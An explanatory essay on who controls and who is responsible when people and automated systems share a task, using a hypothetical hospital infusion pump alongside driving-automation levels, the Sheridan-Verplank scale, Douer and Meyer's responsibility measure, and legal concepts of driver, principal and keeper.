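# Who is in control, and who is responsible, when people and automated systems share a task

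## Kinds of control and kinds of responsibility

When a person and an automated system do a job together, it can be hard to say which of them controls what at a given moment, and therefore who should answer for the result. Pilots and power plant operators have long faced this question, and now many more people do too. In *History and future of human-automation interaction*, Janssen, Donker and colleagues (2019) reviewed fifty years of one research journal and found that automation had spread from specialised uses to ordinary users, such as drivers, who often have no training in how it works. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have all written about the problem, but they mean different things by "control".

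In a hypothetical case, an infusion pump feeds a painkiller into the vein of a hospital patient recovering from surgery. Too little leaves the patient in pain, and too much can stop their breathing. Software in the pump reads the patient's pulse, oxygen level and breathing, and proposes a dose every few minutes. The nurse on duty can accept the proposal, change it or stop the pump. The software proposes raising the rate from 2 to 3 millilitres an hour, the nurse presses "accept", and the pump raises the rate. Who controls the dose?

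"The nurse" is a fair answer, since the rate would have stayed at 2 if the nurse had not pressed the button. An engineer might say "mostly the software", because if the nurse accepts ninety-nine proposals in a hundred, you can predict the dose from the software alone. A hospital lawyer would ask whose duty it was to check. They can all be right, because they are addressing different questions.

SAE International (2018), the engineering society whose vocabulary for automated driving is the car industry's standard, "strongly" discouraged using the word "control" to describe the roles of driver and machine. It pointed out that in law, "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can mean something very different from an engineer's control loop, and that saying a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car. The legal scholar Bryant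 Walker Smith advises anyone who must use the word to define the system they mean: its goals, inputs, processes and outputs where a designer has fixed them, and the authority of people or computers where the designer has not. Smith (2017) notes that engineers do not always do this, and that it gets harder when the work involves both engineering and law.

Laws and accident reports use the word "control" so often that avoiding it is impractical. Writers can instead name the mode of control, which is the arrangement at a given moment for who may act, who may stop the action, and how control passes between them.

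### Manual, supervisory, traded and shared control

Under manual control the nurse types in a rate and the pump holds it. The software plays no part.

Under supervisory control, the person sets goals and watches, and the machine acts until the person intervenes. The nurse enters a target for pain relief and a lowest acceptable breathing rate, and the software then adjusts the dose by itself. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on operating a robot at a distance. Such a robot had to reach some goals unaided while a person chose the next ones.

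In later work on undersea robots, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished shared control from traded control, and engineers still use the distinction. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes them as saying that a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. In a traded version of the pump example, the software controls the dose through the night, the nurse switches to manual while turning the patient in bed, and then she returns control to the software. Each transfer of control is a handover. Traded and supervisory control overlap a good deal, because the nurse usually supervises while the software is in control.

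Abbink and his co-authors define shared control narrowly. The person and the machine must act together, continuously, on a task that either could do alone in good conditions. This excludes warnings and decision support, where the machine only advises and the person still has to decide and act. The pump in the original story, which proposes doses for a nurse to accept, is therefore not an example of shared control. It would be one if it had a rate knob with a small motor inside. The nurse would turn the knob while the motor pushed it towards the rate the software had calculated, and the knob's position would set the flow of the drug. Some lane-keeping systems already work this way, with a steering wheel that presses gently against the driver's hands.

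Researchers use the term "shared control" inconsistently. Abbink and colleagues found no definition that holds across fields, and an early definition of Sheridan's included any arrangement in which a person supervises some variables and directly controls others. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists apply the term to any imperfect automation that needs a human. The difference between shared and traded control matters to the nurse because the motorised knob lets her feel at once that the software is moving toward a higher dose. When control is traded, she may learn of it only from the display, if she is looking. It is less certain that this makes shared control safer. Abbink and colleagues hope shared control will solve many known problems of traded control, but they admit that solid evidence is lacking because researchers, including themselves, have mostly compared it with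 manual control.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms, common in the debate about autonomous weapons, describes what a machine may do without a person's approval. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) define the terms in that context in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves, which is how the nurse's pump works. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. The pump would show the new rate for thirty seconds and then apply it unless the nurse pressed "stop". With the human out of the loop, the pump would change the rate and the nurse could not override it.

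These definitions are clear but can be hard to apply. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but has very little time to do so, and they ask whether a human controls it. The same doubt applies to the pump if the nurse is two rooms away when the thirty seconds begin. A person in the loop may not have real control either. American diplomats argued at international talks on such weapons that an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex exercises little judgment, if any. A person who has the formal power to intervene but lacks the information, time or skill to use it has only nominal control.

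### Authority and ability

Nominal control is possible because a person or system can have either authority or ability without the other. Authority is what they are permitted to do or decide, and ability is what they can in fact do, given their information, time and skill. The nurse has authority without ability if hospital rules let her reject any dose but the screen does not show why the software proposed it. She has ability without authority if she can see that the dose is wrong and knows how to change it, but only a doctor may go outside the pump's programmed limits.

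Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the distinction to explain why operators often have less effect on results than their job descriptions suggest. Some have a duty but lack the authority to carry it out, which is known as a responsibility-authority double bind. Others have the authority, but the automation is too opaque for them to use it well. Douer and Meyer add a less obvious reason, which is chance. A nurse may have every permission and understand the pump perfectly, yet make little difference because patients' reactions to the drug vary so much that her small corrections hardly change the risk of harm.

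### Senses of responsibility

"Responsible", like "control", has several meanings. Douer and Meyer distinguish four, using terms that lawyers and philosophers already used. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as driver or ward nurse. Causal responsibility is how much a person's choices affected the outcome. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it. Douer and Meyer don't define the fourth kind, moral responsibility. It usually concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, which most philosophers think depends on what the person knew and could have done.

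Suppose a pharmacy technician has typed the patient's weight into the pump as 96 kilograms instead of 69, so every dose the software calculates is too high. This is the version of the pump that acts unless someone stops it, and it raises the dose while the nurse is helping another patient. The patient's breathing slows, and he suffers lasting injury.

The nurse has role responsibility, because watching that pump was her job that night. She has almost no causal responsibility, because she made no choice that affected the dose, and almost any nurse on the same round would have missed the same thirty seconds. The technician's slip made far more difference, as did the hospital's decision to give one nurse so many patients and a pump that does not wait for her. She is also hard to blame morally, since she could not see the wrong weight and was busy with someone who needed her. Her legal liability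 is unclear and would vary by country. A court might find that she neglected a duty, make the hospital pay as her employer, or hold the manufacturer liable.

Small changes to the story change who has which kind of responsibility. If the nurse saw the new rate, thought it odd and let it pass because she wanted to finish her paperwork, her choice made a difference and she deserves some blame for it. If a visitor leans on a pump that is waiting for approval and presses "accept" with his elbow, he has causal responsibility but no role. The combination in the original version of the accident troubles people most. Douer and Meyer warn that a person in that position may carry full legal responsibility for a bad outcome to which she contributed very little.

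### The six levels of driving automation

Much of the evidence about divided control comes from cars. The standard terms there are the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The levels describe how a driver and an automated system divide the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination.

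| Level | What the feature does | Who must watch the road | Who takes over when the feature cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warns or helps for a moment, as in automatic emergency braking | The driver | The driver is already driving |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | The driver | The driver, at once |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver, at once |
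| 3, conditional | Does the whole driving task in limited conditions, such as traffic jams | The system | The person in the driver's seat, on request |
| 4, high | Does the whole driving task in limited conditions, as in a local driverless taxi | The system | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop if nobody else drives |
| 5, full | Does the whole driving task wherever a human could drive | The system | The system, as at level 4 |

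The main divide is between levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, tells users of level 1 and 2 features that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals. Users of a feature at level 3 or above are not driving, even if they are in the driver's seat.

Level 3 is awkward because the person need not watch the road but must be ready to drive when the car signals them to take over. ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, expect the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after that signal. If the person does not respond, the car may have a last-resort measure, such as stopping in its lane.

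A level applies to the feature in use, and one car can have features at different levels, such as adaptive cruise control at level 1 and automated valet parking at level 4. A higher level does not mean a more sophisticated feature. SAE International notes that driverless shuttles on closed airport tracks have met the terms of level 4 for decades, although a level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is technically much harder to build. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can establish it.

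The levels describe the role a person is expected to play, not how well the person plays it. A driver who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the driver's role, as the 2021 edition puts it, "even while s/he is neglecting it". Under the 2018 edition, even someone who has fallen asleep while using a level 3 feature is still the person who must take over. Readers can therefore use the levels to work out much of a person's role responsibility, but not whether the person is able to fulfil it.

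### Which mode is in force?

It is often difficult to tell which mode applied at the time of an accident, partly because modes change so fast. Automatic emergency braking can override a driver in an instant. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system in American fighter aircraft that takes over the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. The pilot does not choose when this happens. People who can choose when to change modes can prepare for it, but they may be too busy to make the change.

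Different parts of a task can also be under different modes of control at the same time. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver whose steering wheel applies guiding forces while adaptive cruise control manages the speed, so steering is shared and speed is traded. In a 2019 crash at Key Largo, Florida, the driver was pressing the accelerator while his car's Autopilot steered. Control of the pump could also be mixed, with software adjusting the steady flow, a nurse approving any extra dose, and alarm limits that someone set earlier by hand.

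People can also be wrong about which mode a system is in. Janssen and colleagues define a mode as the state of the system that determines how it responds to its user and surroundings. Ordinary cruise control and adaptive cruise control, which slows for the car ahead, are two modes, and a driver who mixes them up may expect the car to brake when it won't. This kind of false belief about what the automation is doing or will do is called mode confusion. It is more likely when a system has many modes and some of them change automatically. De Winter and colleagues cite studies that link errors about modes to aviation accidents and to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

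Suppose, finally, that the day nurse switched the pump from waiting for approval to acting unless stopped, and forgot to mention it. The night nurse sees a proposed rate increase she does not like and leaves it unanswered, believing it will lapse. Thirty seconds later the pump raises the rate. The doctor thinks that a nurse approves every change. The manufacturer's manual describes the nurse as a supervisor who let the change through. The pump's log will show which setting was active, but not whether the night nurse had good reason to believe otherwise, or whose job it was to tell her.

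Four accounts of control lead to different judgments of that night. Many engineers treat control as influence over the outcome, which they try to measure, and they have drawn up scales that rank how much of a task the machine does. Lawyers tend to treat it as a role, such as driver or operator, whose duties bind the holder even when she performs them badly. Some philosophers require meaningful human control, which means that a system must respond to relevant human reasons and its conduct must trace back to a person who understands it. Critics of human oversight think that the night nurse had control in name only, and that her main function is to take the blame when something goes wrong.

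## The engineering view: control is influence that can be measured

To an engineer, anything that can change a system's behaviour has some control over it. When the pump raised the dose against the night nurse's wishes, the software changed the flow of the drug, and she could have prevented this by pressing "stop". The day nurse influenced the dose by switching the setting, and whoever programmed the pump's upper limit months earlier influenced it too. All of them had some control, and an engineer wants to know how much each had and over which part of the job.

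*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as having enough influence on a situation to make it develop, or stay, the way the controller prefers. Below that threshold, people may still affect what happens but cannot steer it. The paper gives the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example of too little control. Trading programs, along with other factors, sent the stock market into a sudden fall, and the programs traded too fast and on too large a scale for people to manage.

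The basic mechanism is the feedback loop, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener put at the centre of cybernetics, his study of control in animals and machines. A controller senses the situation, acts, senses the effect and corrects its next action. The pump's software measures the patient's breathing, changes the rate and measures the breathing again. If the sensor slips off the patient and the pump continues on a fixed schedule, the loop is open, because the pump no longer receives information about its effect. A nurse two rooms away from the pump's display is also outside the loop, because the nurse can't see that information.

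Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish direct control, which people exercise in the moment, from indirect control, which they exercise beforehand through rules, training or software. Whoever set the pump's upper limit was exercising indirect control. Such control becomes less reliable as time passes and the situation grows more complicated. For example, a limit that suited last year's patients may be wrong for a patient tonight. Flemisch and colleagues argue that eventually most of the people concerned would stop calling it control.

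Engineers have long graded control. Test pilots use the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale of 1969 to rate how well an aircraft handles, and its central question is "Is it controllable?" The scale grades how well a person can manage a machine, so engineers needed a different one to describe how much of the work the machine does by itself.

### The ten-step scale

At first, engineers tended to give each task wholly to the person or the machine. Janssen and colleagues connect this with a rule of thumb from 1951, that people are better at judgement and machines at repetitive tasks. The rule is hard to apply because researchers use different criteria for a good division. For example, software should set the dose rate if a hospital cares most about steady doses, but a nurse should set it at least some of the time if the priority is keeping nurses in practice in case the software fails.

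*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a finer scale, with ten steps between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. Sheridan and Verplank were studying how people remotely operate the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles. Many later writers use the wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which the table below paraphrases and applies to the pump.

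| Step | What the computer does | The pump at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The nurse works out a rate and types it in |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every rate that the prescription allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three rates |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends 3 millilitres an hour, and the nurse types in a rate |
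| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The pump applies the new rate when the nurse presses "accept" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The pump applies the new rate after thirty seconds unless the nurse presses "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump changes the rate and sends the nurse a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The nurse has to open the log to learn of the change |
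| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software determines whether the change is worth a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The pump changes the rate, and no button the nurse presses has any effect |

A pump with a human in the loop is at step 5 and one with a human on the loop is at step 6, so the day nurse moved the pump by a single step. For a colleague who was busy elsewhere, that step mattered more than all the ones below it, because from step 6 onwards, but not before, the rate changes even if the nurse does nothing.

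The steps form a ranking, but they are not evenly spaced and do not all rank the same thing. Up to step 6 they differ mainly in who makes the decision, while steps 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the nurse learns afterwards. A pump at step 7 that lets her undo the change might leave her with more control than a pump at step 6 that gives her three seconds to object.

Flemisch and colleagues trace the six levels of driving automation to an earlier scale that likened a driver and an automated car to a rider and a horse. A rider can keep a tight rein and direct the horse closely, loosen the rein and leave more to the horse, or do something in between.

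People who hand a whole task to a machine tend to lose track of what is going on, and do badly when they have to take over. Researchers hoped that the middle of such scales would solve this problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, using a task in which conditions kept changing. More than twenty years later, the National Academies committee reviewed this line of research and found that intermediate levels gave people a better grasp of the situation than full automation did, but that the improvement was generally too small to make up for what they had lost.

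### Four functions

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore split any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

In the pump that waits for approval, sensors acquire most of the information, though the nurse can add to it by looking at the patient. The software does nearly all the analysis, using the readings to estimate how much more of the drug the patient can take. It also proposes a decision, but the nurse has the final say. The pump's motor then carries out the decision automatically.

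Two hospitals might both use this pump at step 5 but supervise it differently. In one, a nurse at the bedside can count the patient's breaths, look at the colour of his lips and ask him how much pain he is in. In the other, a nurse in a control room supervises twelve pumps and sees only what their sensors report. She can reject a dose only if the software's figures look wrong to her, so if a faulty sensor leads the software to choose the wrong dose, she will probably miss the error. Douer and Meyer ask what responsibility a person in her position can have without an independent source of information.

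The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They first consider how each choice would affect people's workload, their grasp of the situation, their tendency to trust the machine too much, and their skills over the years. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

There is evidence that it matters which function is automated. After reviewing the experiments, the National Academies committee concluded that AI is most useful, and least likely to reduce people's awareness of what is happening, when it helps them take in and combine large amounts of information. AI that recommends decisions can help if people can easily see the basis for its advice, but it may also bias them. People's awareness suffers most when AI completes an entire function, from gathering the data to carrying out the action. By this reasoning,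 a hospital that can afford only one improvement should probably buy its nurses a clearer display of the patient's breathing rather than a pump that acts alone.

The committee treats two other design choices as separate from the level of automation. The first is how much time people spend under automated rather than manual control. In a 2004 experiment, Kaber and Endsley found that this mostly affected people's workload, while the level of automation mostly affected their grasp of the situation. The second is how detailed a person's instructions have to be. A nurse might program every setting for every patient, or choose from a short list of ready-made plans, such as "first night after surgery". In tests with people controlling several drones at once, ready-made plans reduced workload. But the committee warns that people who give only broad instructions may be less likely to notice when they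 need to step in.

### Do levels hide how much person and machine depend on each other?

Some specialists think schemes of levels are a mistake, with no proper scientific basis and little use. The National Academies committee lists Bradshaw and colleagues, Dekker and Woods, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the American military, among these critics. The critics also say the schemes fix the division of work in advance and treat person and machine as interchangeable, as if a designer could move a function from one to the other without changing anything else.

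The pump illustrates this concern. Suppose the patient rolls over and the oxygen sensor slips halfway off his finger. The software registers a fall in oxygen and proposes a lower dose. A nurse at the bedside can see the loose sensor, but she will connect it with the proposal only if the screen shows which reading led to the proposal. The software can't get a good reading until she puts the sensor back. A chart that lists "acquiring information" as the machine's function omits that the nurse and the software depend on each other to do it.

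Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and others have proposed an alternative called coactive design. Designers start from how the partners depend on each other in sensing, planning and acting, and use this to decide how much the machine should do alone. Johnson and his colleagues have since developed detailed methods for comparing divisions of work and finding where people and machines could support each other. Flemisch and colleagues similarly object that the four functions describe what each partner does about the situation but not what they do about each other. They would add functions such as observing the partner, noticing when the two are interfering with each other, resolving the conflict, and agreeing on who does what.

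Kaber and Endsley, according to the National Academies committee, argue that the levels give a precise meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous" and let researchers study systematically how automation affects awareness, workload and performance. A system can also move between levels while it is running. Designers can't avoid the choices the levels describe, since somebody has to decide whether the pump will wait for the nurse.

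The last two points are hard to dispute. The day nurse changed the pump's level with one switch, and the change mattered a great deal. It is also unfair to accuse Parasuraman and colleagues of thinking that machines simply replace people, since they write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The claim about systematic study is weaker, and Kaber himself has raised doubts about it. In their reply to him, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with his suggestion that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions don't match observations in real workplaces. They want researchers to spend less time on artificial tasks and more on the problems of people who design real ones.

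So the levels are useful for recording what a system's designers allow each party to do, but much less reliable for predicting what a tired nurse will do with a particular pump. Coactive design takes more work because the designer has to examine each dependency, but doing so makes the designer more likely to notice the loose sensor.

### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

Once engineers have divided the work, they can ask whether the division is reasonable. Flemisch and co-authors have argued since 2012 that ability, authority, control and responsibility must be consistent with one another. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A hospital should not hold a nurse responsible for a dose she was not allowed to change, and it should not allow her to change doses she has no training to judge. Control should go to whoever has both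 the ability and the authority, and those who have more control should bear more of the responsibility. When a machine has control, responsibility passes to the people behind it.

In their 2024 chapter, Flemisch and colleagues add autonomy and accountability to the list. They hold that people can be accountable for a situation if they have enough ability, autonomy and authority to control it. Ability in turn depends on conditions that an employer can influence, such as a workload that is neither too high nor too low and trust in the machine that matches how good it is.

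The best-known violation of the principle is the double bind, in which someone has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. Douer and Meyer take this idea from David Woods. Suppose the hospital makes the nurse responsible for preventing overdoses, but only a doctor may set the pump below its programmed minimum. The patient's breathing slows, the pump is already at its minimum, and the doctor is not answering. The nurse can stop the pump and break the rule, or obey the rule and fail in her duty if the patient is injured. She can't avoid this by being more careful, because the people who wrote the rules created the problem.

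Ability, authority and responsibility may match when a system is designed but not throughout its use, because ability can change from minute to minute while authority and responsibility usually stay the same. When the nurse goes to help another patient, her ability to supervise the pump drops almost to nothing, but she still has authority over it and is responsible for it. Car engineers have tried to address this by controlling the handover. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, the automation gave up control only when it detected signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. If the driver did not respond, it brought the car to a safe stop.

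The same engineers deliberately broke the principle in one case. In an emergency that developed too fast for a human to react, the automation took control, but the driver could still override it. The driver then had more authority than ability. The engineers accepted this because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

The principle gives designers a goal, but to apply it they also need to know how much control each party really has. They can't learn this from a job description or from the ten-step scale.

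### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model measures a person's responsibility for an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The score depends on how much better you could predict the outcome if you knew everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. If you could then predict it perfectly, the person contributed nothing of their own and the score is 0. If your prediction would be no better than before, the person determined the outcome and the score is 1. Most cases are somewhere in between.

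To put a number on this, Douer and Meyer use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from the mathematical theory of information. For an outcome Z, such as whether the pump raises the rate, the entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each possible result, and the sign Σ means that you add up the terms for all of them. If the result is certain, the entropy is 0. If there are two equally likely results, as with a fair coin, it is 1 bit, the most that two results can give. If one result has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, it is about 0.47, because you would usually guess right.

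H(Z | automation) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once you know what the automation did. The human share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

human share = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Here is a simple worked example. The pump's software gives one of two verdicts, "raise" or "hold", each in half of all cases. The nurse sees every verdict and always has the last word. She agrees equally often with "raise" and with "hold", so the rate goes up in half of all cases and H(Z) is 1. If she agrees 80% of the time, then, once you know the verdict, there is an 80% chance of one result and a 20% chance of the other. The remaining uncertainty is

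H(Z | automation) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72

and since H(Z) is 1, her share is also 0.72. The same calculation for other rates of agreement gives the following shares.

| How often the nurse agrees | Verdicts she overrules in every 100 | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the nurse has the same authority to overrule any verdict, and no dose changes against her will. Yet her share of control ranges from all to none. When she accepts 99 of every 100 proposals, her share is 0.08, so an engineer might say that the software mostly controls the dose.

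The share is an average over many cases, not a description of any one of them. Douer and Meyer contrast it with a measure from the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that applies to a single past event. That measure gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's action to make the difference. If the pump needs one nurse's approval and she gives it, N is 0 and she scores 1. If two nurses pressed "accept" when one press was enough, each scores 1/2. A nurse who approves a fatal dose can score 1 for that dose even though her share of control over the pump's doses in general is 0.08. An accident investigator might want the score for the single dose, but Douer and Meyer want the average share because they are trying to help people choose between designs before anything has gone wrong.

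### A better machine leaves the person a smaller share

Douer and Meyer applied their measure to an imaginary weapon system that classifies the objects it detects as targets or lookalikes. The operator decides whether to engage each one. The operator and the machine use different evidence, such as a visual image and a radio signal, and each distinguishes targets from lookalikes with a certain accuracy. The calculation assumes that the operator knows how accurate the machine is and combines both sources of evidence in the best possible way. When one object in five was a real target, the operator's share was roughly as follows.

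| Machine's accuracy compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

("Accuracy" here stands for a statistical measure of how far apart the two kinds of object appear to each observer.)

The operator makes the final decision in every row. The operator's share of control shrinks only because a sensible person relies more on a machine that is usually right. A manufacturer who improves the pump's software reduces the nurse's share without reducing her authority, possibly without anyone noticing. A high share would also be a poor goal, because the manufacturer could achieve it by making the software worse.

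The person's share rises again when the machine is designed around different priorities from their own. In one version of the calculation, the machine was three times as accurate as the operator, and the operator's share was below 0.1. The share rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 when the values the machine was designed to place on hitting a target and sparing a non-target were very different from the operator's. The operator then had reason to ignore even a very accurate machine. Similarly, a nurse who is most afraid of stopping the patient's breathing should be wary of software whose designers were mainly concerned about pain.

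Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share only when they add something the machine lacks, such as their own source of information or better judgement about what to do. The bedside nurse can do this, but the nurse in the control room usually can't. They therefore call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop "misleading".

### What the share leaves out

The share measures influence that the automation does not account for, regardless of whether the person's judgement is good. If the nurse ignores the screen and raises the dose whenever a coin lands heads, the software's verdict no longer helps predict what the pump will do. Her share is therefore 1, which counts as complete control even though she is endangering the patient. If she instead does the opposite of every verdict, her share is 0, because anyone who knows the verdict can predict what she will do.

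The share also doesn't distinguish careful agreement from careless agreement. Suppose one nurse checks every proposal against the patient and agrees with 99% of them because the software is excellent, while another presses "accept" without looking and overrules one proposal in a hundred at random. Both have a share of 0.08. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to find out whether each nurse overrules the software when it is wrong, perhaps by including a few false proposals in a training exercise.

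The measure also doesn't separate the person from other causes that the automation doesn't predict. Douer and Meyer assume no random error inside the combined system, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the person. If the pump had a sticky valve that sometimes delivered the wrong rate, the resulting uncertainty would be counted in the nurse's share.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the calculation for the weapon assumes an operator who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. Few people meet either condition. They suggest that designers could test how the share changes when people overrate themselves or underrate the machine. They also mention a first experiment in which the model could predict how much responsibility people actually took on. Another limit they acknowledge is that, for a real system, someone has to estimate all the probabilities from its known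 properties or from long observation. Rough estimates may be enough, though, since the share often depends mainly on how the person's accuracy compares with the machine's.

The model also ignores time, which is a more serious limit for the pump. In the weapon example, a human in the loop and a human on the loop get the same share, because in both cases the operator considers the evidence and chooses. Douer and Meyer reasonably conclude that the two arrangements are sometimes less different than people suppose, but this holds only if the operator has time to choose. A calculation that treats a busy nurse's silence as consent will get her share wrong. Douer and Meyer want future versions to account for how long a decision takes and how much information a person can handle in that time.

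Finally, the measure assumes that the system does not change over time. If the manufacturer updates the software in June, a share the hospital calculated from May records may no longer be right. The same is true if the nurses gradually learn to trust the pump and stop checking it. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at intervals to see whether the result stops changing. If the pump's software keeps learning, the result may never stop changing.

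## The legal view: control is a role that carries duties

Measuring a nurse's share of control over the pump could take months, and an injured patient needs to know sooner who will pay for his care. Lawyers therefore usually start from a role, such as driver, employer or keeper. Whoever holds the role when harm occurs has its duties, even if they were doing nothing at the time. A nurse who almost always agrees with the software has the same duty to check each dose as one who overrules it half the time.

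The main argument for this approach is that somebody must be answerable before anyone knows what went wrong. The patient in the pump accident does not know that a technician mistyped his weight or that a day nurse changed a setting. The hospital has the log and the manufacturer has the code, so if he had to prove who actually controlled the dose before he could claim, he would depend on evidence from the people he was suing. A rule that makes the hospital answerable lets him claim without that proof, and the hospital can then argue with the manufacturer about who should bear the cost.

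Roles also give people a reason to be careful. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, says that liability compensates people whom others have injured and that the risk of liability makes people act reasonably. A hospital that knows it will have to pay for overdoses has a reason to refuse to buy a bad pump, test the one it buys and train its staff.

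This second argument depends on who holds the role. The threat of a lawsuit cannot help a nurse with twelve patients be in two rooms at once, but it may lead her employer to hire another nurse. Lawmakers have assigned the role in several ways.

### The driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. It also requires that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". The treaty thus links the driver's role to the ability to control the vehicle, but it does not specify how much of the driving the driver must do in person.

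When carmakers began selling systems that steer and brake, people began to ask whether driver assistance was compatible with the rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records that the international carmakers' association responded by proposing limits for automated systems. Under an amendment that took effect in 2016, driver assistance systems comply if they meet international technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

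Self-driving cars needed a different solution. Eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed one in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), a document of UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts talks on the treaty. Under their proposed Article 34 bis, the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system. This lets a country treat a car with nobody driving it as though the requirement had been met, without making the software a driver or abolishing the requirement.

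The amendment applies only to systems that carry out all the moment-to-moment work of driving, including watching the road, so ordinary driver assistance does not qualify. The system must also comply with technical rules and with the country's own law on how people may use such vehicles. The effect is limited to that country, so no country has to admit automated cars just because its neighbour does. The United Nations recorded the amendment's acceptance in January 2022, and it came into force that July.

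By design, Article 34 bis does not specify who is responsible for speeding, insurance and children without seat belts when nobody has to be the driver. Each country decides, and Britain and Germany have made different choices.

### The principal

In American law, an employer must pay for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their jobs, even if the employer had no part in it. The law defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of this area of law by the American Law Institute, treats an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done.

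In law, control depends on the right to give directions, which an employer has even if it never uses it. If the night nurse carelessly lets a dangerous dose through, the hospital owes the patient compensation even if every manager was asleep at home. If she came from a staffing agency, a court might have to decide whether the agency or the hospital had the right to direct her work that night.

Software cannot take the nurse's place in this arrangement. It can't agree to act for anyone, and it has no money to pay a judgment. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. So what engineers call an "AI agent", a system that chooses its own steps, is not an agent in this legal sense.

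Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts. In 2022 the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its real policy required passengers to apply before flying. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including fees. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

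### The keeper

Under Article 1242 of the French Civil Code, the keeper of a thing is responsible for damage it causes. This role does not depend on employment or carelessness. France's highest civil court defined a keeper in 1941, in a case where a thief stole a Dr Franck's car, then ran over and killed a postman with it. The court held that Franck was no longer the keeper because the theft had deprived him of the "use, direction and control" of the car.

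All three words describe a person's power over a thing at the time of the accident. A keeper who has that power cannot escape liability by proving that he was careful. He generally has to show an outside cause that he could neither foresee nor resist, or that the victim was at fault. This helps victims, who don't have to find out whether the keeper did anything wrong.

The court has applied this idea even to a young child. In a 1984 case, a three-year-old boy fell from a makeshift swing with a stick in his hand and injured another child's eye. The court held that he was the keeper of the stick because he had its use, direction and control, whether or not he was old enough to understand what he was doing. The ruling seems harsh to the boy, but its purpose was to compensate the injured child, and a family's insurance usually pays.

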